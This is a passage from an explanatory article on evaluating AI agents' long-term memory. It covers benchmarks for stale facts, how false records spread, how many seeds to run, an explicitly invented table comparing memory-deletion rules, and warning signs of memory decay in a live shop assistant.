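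The penalty can change which system looks best. After a month, MemoryOS scored 112.8 for including the right facts and Nemori scored 105.4. With the penalty, Nemori led 90.0 to 84.4.

Uddin and colleagues also examined 75 errors, 25 from each kind of task. Outdated facts caused 16 of them, and incomplete retrieval caused 50. More forgetting might have prevented some of the 16 but would probably have added to the 50. The problem persists in newer models. *When Memory Spans Months*, from Genies, where several of the researchers work, reports a check on one of the ten users. Models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored 13 to 25 out of 100 for recalling facts over a quarter.

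### When nobody says that a fact has changed

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which new information makes an old memory false without directly contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work and later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark has 400 such cases and asks about each in three ways. A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work. A loaded question assumes they do, as in "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" A practical question asks for a commute plan without mentioning the bike or the leg.

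Among existing models and memory systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 55.2 percent overall. When the old and new statements concerned the same fact, it answered 92 percent of direct questions correctly, 71 percent of practical ones and 30 percent of loaded ones. A test with only direct questions would make an agent look much better at dropping old beliefs than it is.

LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems, retrieved the new information for 77.5 percent of loaded questions, but even when it did, 99 percent of the answers failed. When a new entry arrives, Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMem, immediately checks which older entries it affects. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem scored 68.0 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for the model alone. It did well on direct and loaded questions but got only 32 to 43 percent of practical ones right.

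STALE can't measure compounding, because the systems it tests don't write their answers back to memory. It also doesn't show how often a system would reject a fact that is still true, because every case contains a fact that has become false. Its three forms of question are easy to reuse in a test of decay, though. In the shop, they could be "Does a case of candles still cost $84?", "At $84 a case, how many can we afford?" and "Plan October's candle order."

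### How many runs to make

An average can be far from the result of almost every run. In Chen and colleagues' 220 runs, the final false share averaged 79 percent, but only 18 runs (8.2 percent) ended within ten percentage points of that average. The median was 98 percent, and 68.2 percent of runs ended within ten points of it, but it doesn't show that the store largely recovered in 39 runs.

Small early differences can decide how much of the store ends up false. In two runs with the same model, the first search returned seven false records out of eight. In one run the model still gave the true answer, and 7 percent of the store was false at the end. In the other it repeated the false value, and 99 percent was false.

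These runs differed only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. In this experiment, the seed also selected the topic and the false value. Differences between seeds appeared to explain 2.0 percent of the variation in results with three seeds, but explained 68.8 percent with nine. Different models given the same seed tended to produce similar results, so 45 runs (five models on nine seeds) provided only as much information as 12 independent ones.

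Using too few seeds also made one correlation look stronger than it did with more seeds. When Chen and colleagues used three seeds, the models that copied false records most readily early on also ended most often with a store of mostly false records, with a correlation of up to 0.98. With 44 seeds, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.80, depending on how many early steps they counted. Mishra and Mishra also found large differences between seeds, with success on updated facts varying by up to 45 percentage points for a memory that searches old records.

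A team should therefore add more seeds before adding models, and use the same seeds in every arm. Comparing two arms seed by seed cancels much of the variation, because an unusually hard set of facts affects both arms.

Three seeds are too few to compare two arms, even if one arm wins on all three. Under a two-sided sign test, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided 25 percent of the time. If one arm wins on 15 of 20 seeds, the probability falls to about 4 percent. Twenty seeds is a sensible minimum, and a team looking for a small difference needs forty or more.

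Testing a fading memory needn't be expensive. Mishra and Mishra ran 23,440 sessions for $42.57, mostly with small models. At that price, a test with five arms, 20 seeds per arm and 150 sessions per run would cost about $27, although a larger model could cost many times more.

The report on the test should show each run as a dot, along with the difference between arms for each seed. It should also give the share of runs that crossed a limit the team chose before seeing the results, such as a store that is more than half false. The dots will show whether the runs split into two groups, as Chen and colleagues' did. Runs with fading may not, because Chen and colleagues' stores never deleted anything.

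### An invented result, read step by step

The figures in this table are invented. They represent averages over 20 seeds after 26 simulated weeks, in a test where runs in the same arm ended with similar results.

| Arm | Entries | False entries | False share | Planted errors alive (of 40) | True facts retrievable (of 100) | Repeated mistakes | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 36 | 90 | 18% | 70% |
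| Random | 400 | 100 | 25% | 22 | 62 | 21% | 61% |
| Age | 400 | 92 | 23% | 20 | 50 | 25% | 57% |
| Disuse | 400 | 80 | 20% | 18 | 54 | 24% | 58% |
| Evidence | 400 | 24 | 6% | 5 | 71 | 10% | 74% |

A vendor might advertise that deleting unused memories lowered the share of false memories from 25 to 20 percent and halved the number of planted errors remaining, from 36 to 18.

Random removal left 22 planted errors in memory, so any cut of this size would probably have removed 14 of the 18 errors that disappeared under the disuse rule. Choosing memories by disuse accounts for only the other four.

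The agent could still retrieve 62 true facts after random removal but only 54 under the disuse rule, so the rule removed four more errors but lost eight more true facts. It lost more facts even though its store held more true entries (320, against 300 after random removal), because many of those entries repeated the same popular facts, while the rule had deleted every copy of facts that the agent seldom needed.

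Peng and colleagues' coding results allow a rough estimate of this tradeoff. If the agent uses each of these 12 items once, removing the four errors adds about 0.3 successful tasks, and losing the eight facts results in about 2.8 fewer. Unsafe actions decrease overall, because removing the errors prevents about 1.3 and losing the facts causes about 0.7. An owner who fears a harmful action far more than a failed task might still choose the disuse rule.

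The last step is to check which errors survived. If 16 of the 18 were among the 20 that came up every week, the disuse rule would have removed nearly all the errors the agent seldom used and left most of the ones that affected its daily work. For this shop, the evidence arm is clearly better, provided the owner can pay for the checks. If she can't and only needs to save space, random removal would have been better than the disuse rule on every measure of the agent's work.

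### Warning signs in a live system

A system that passed the test can still go wrong when its work changes. Its owner should store regular snapshots of the memory and a list of known errors and corrections somewhere the agent can't alter them. She can use them to look for the following signs of trouble.

- **Answers change with the time since last use.** Copy the memory, move the copy's clock forward 30 days and repeat a set of important questions. Ask each one several times at both dates, because a model's answers vary anyway. If an answer changes consistently without any new information, the entry behind it has probably faded.
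- **Corrections vanish.** Every week, check that the agent can still retrieve each correction on the list. The most urgent case is a missing correction when a plan based on the error is still in memory.
- **Old errors return in new words.** A search for "$48" won't find "$4 a candle" or "candles earn a 50 percent markup". Search for values calculated from the error too, and follow the links from the original entry.
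- **The agent knows about a change but doesn't act on it.** If it gives the new price when asked but plans an order at the old one, the correction is in memory and isn't guiding its work.
- **The agent keeps asking for things it has already been told.** Repeated questions and lookups can keep task success steady while the memory loses facts that people then have to supply again.

If any of the first three signs appears, the owner should pause deletion before looking for the cause, because the next scheduled cleanup could remove the entries needed to find it.
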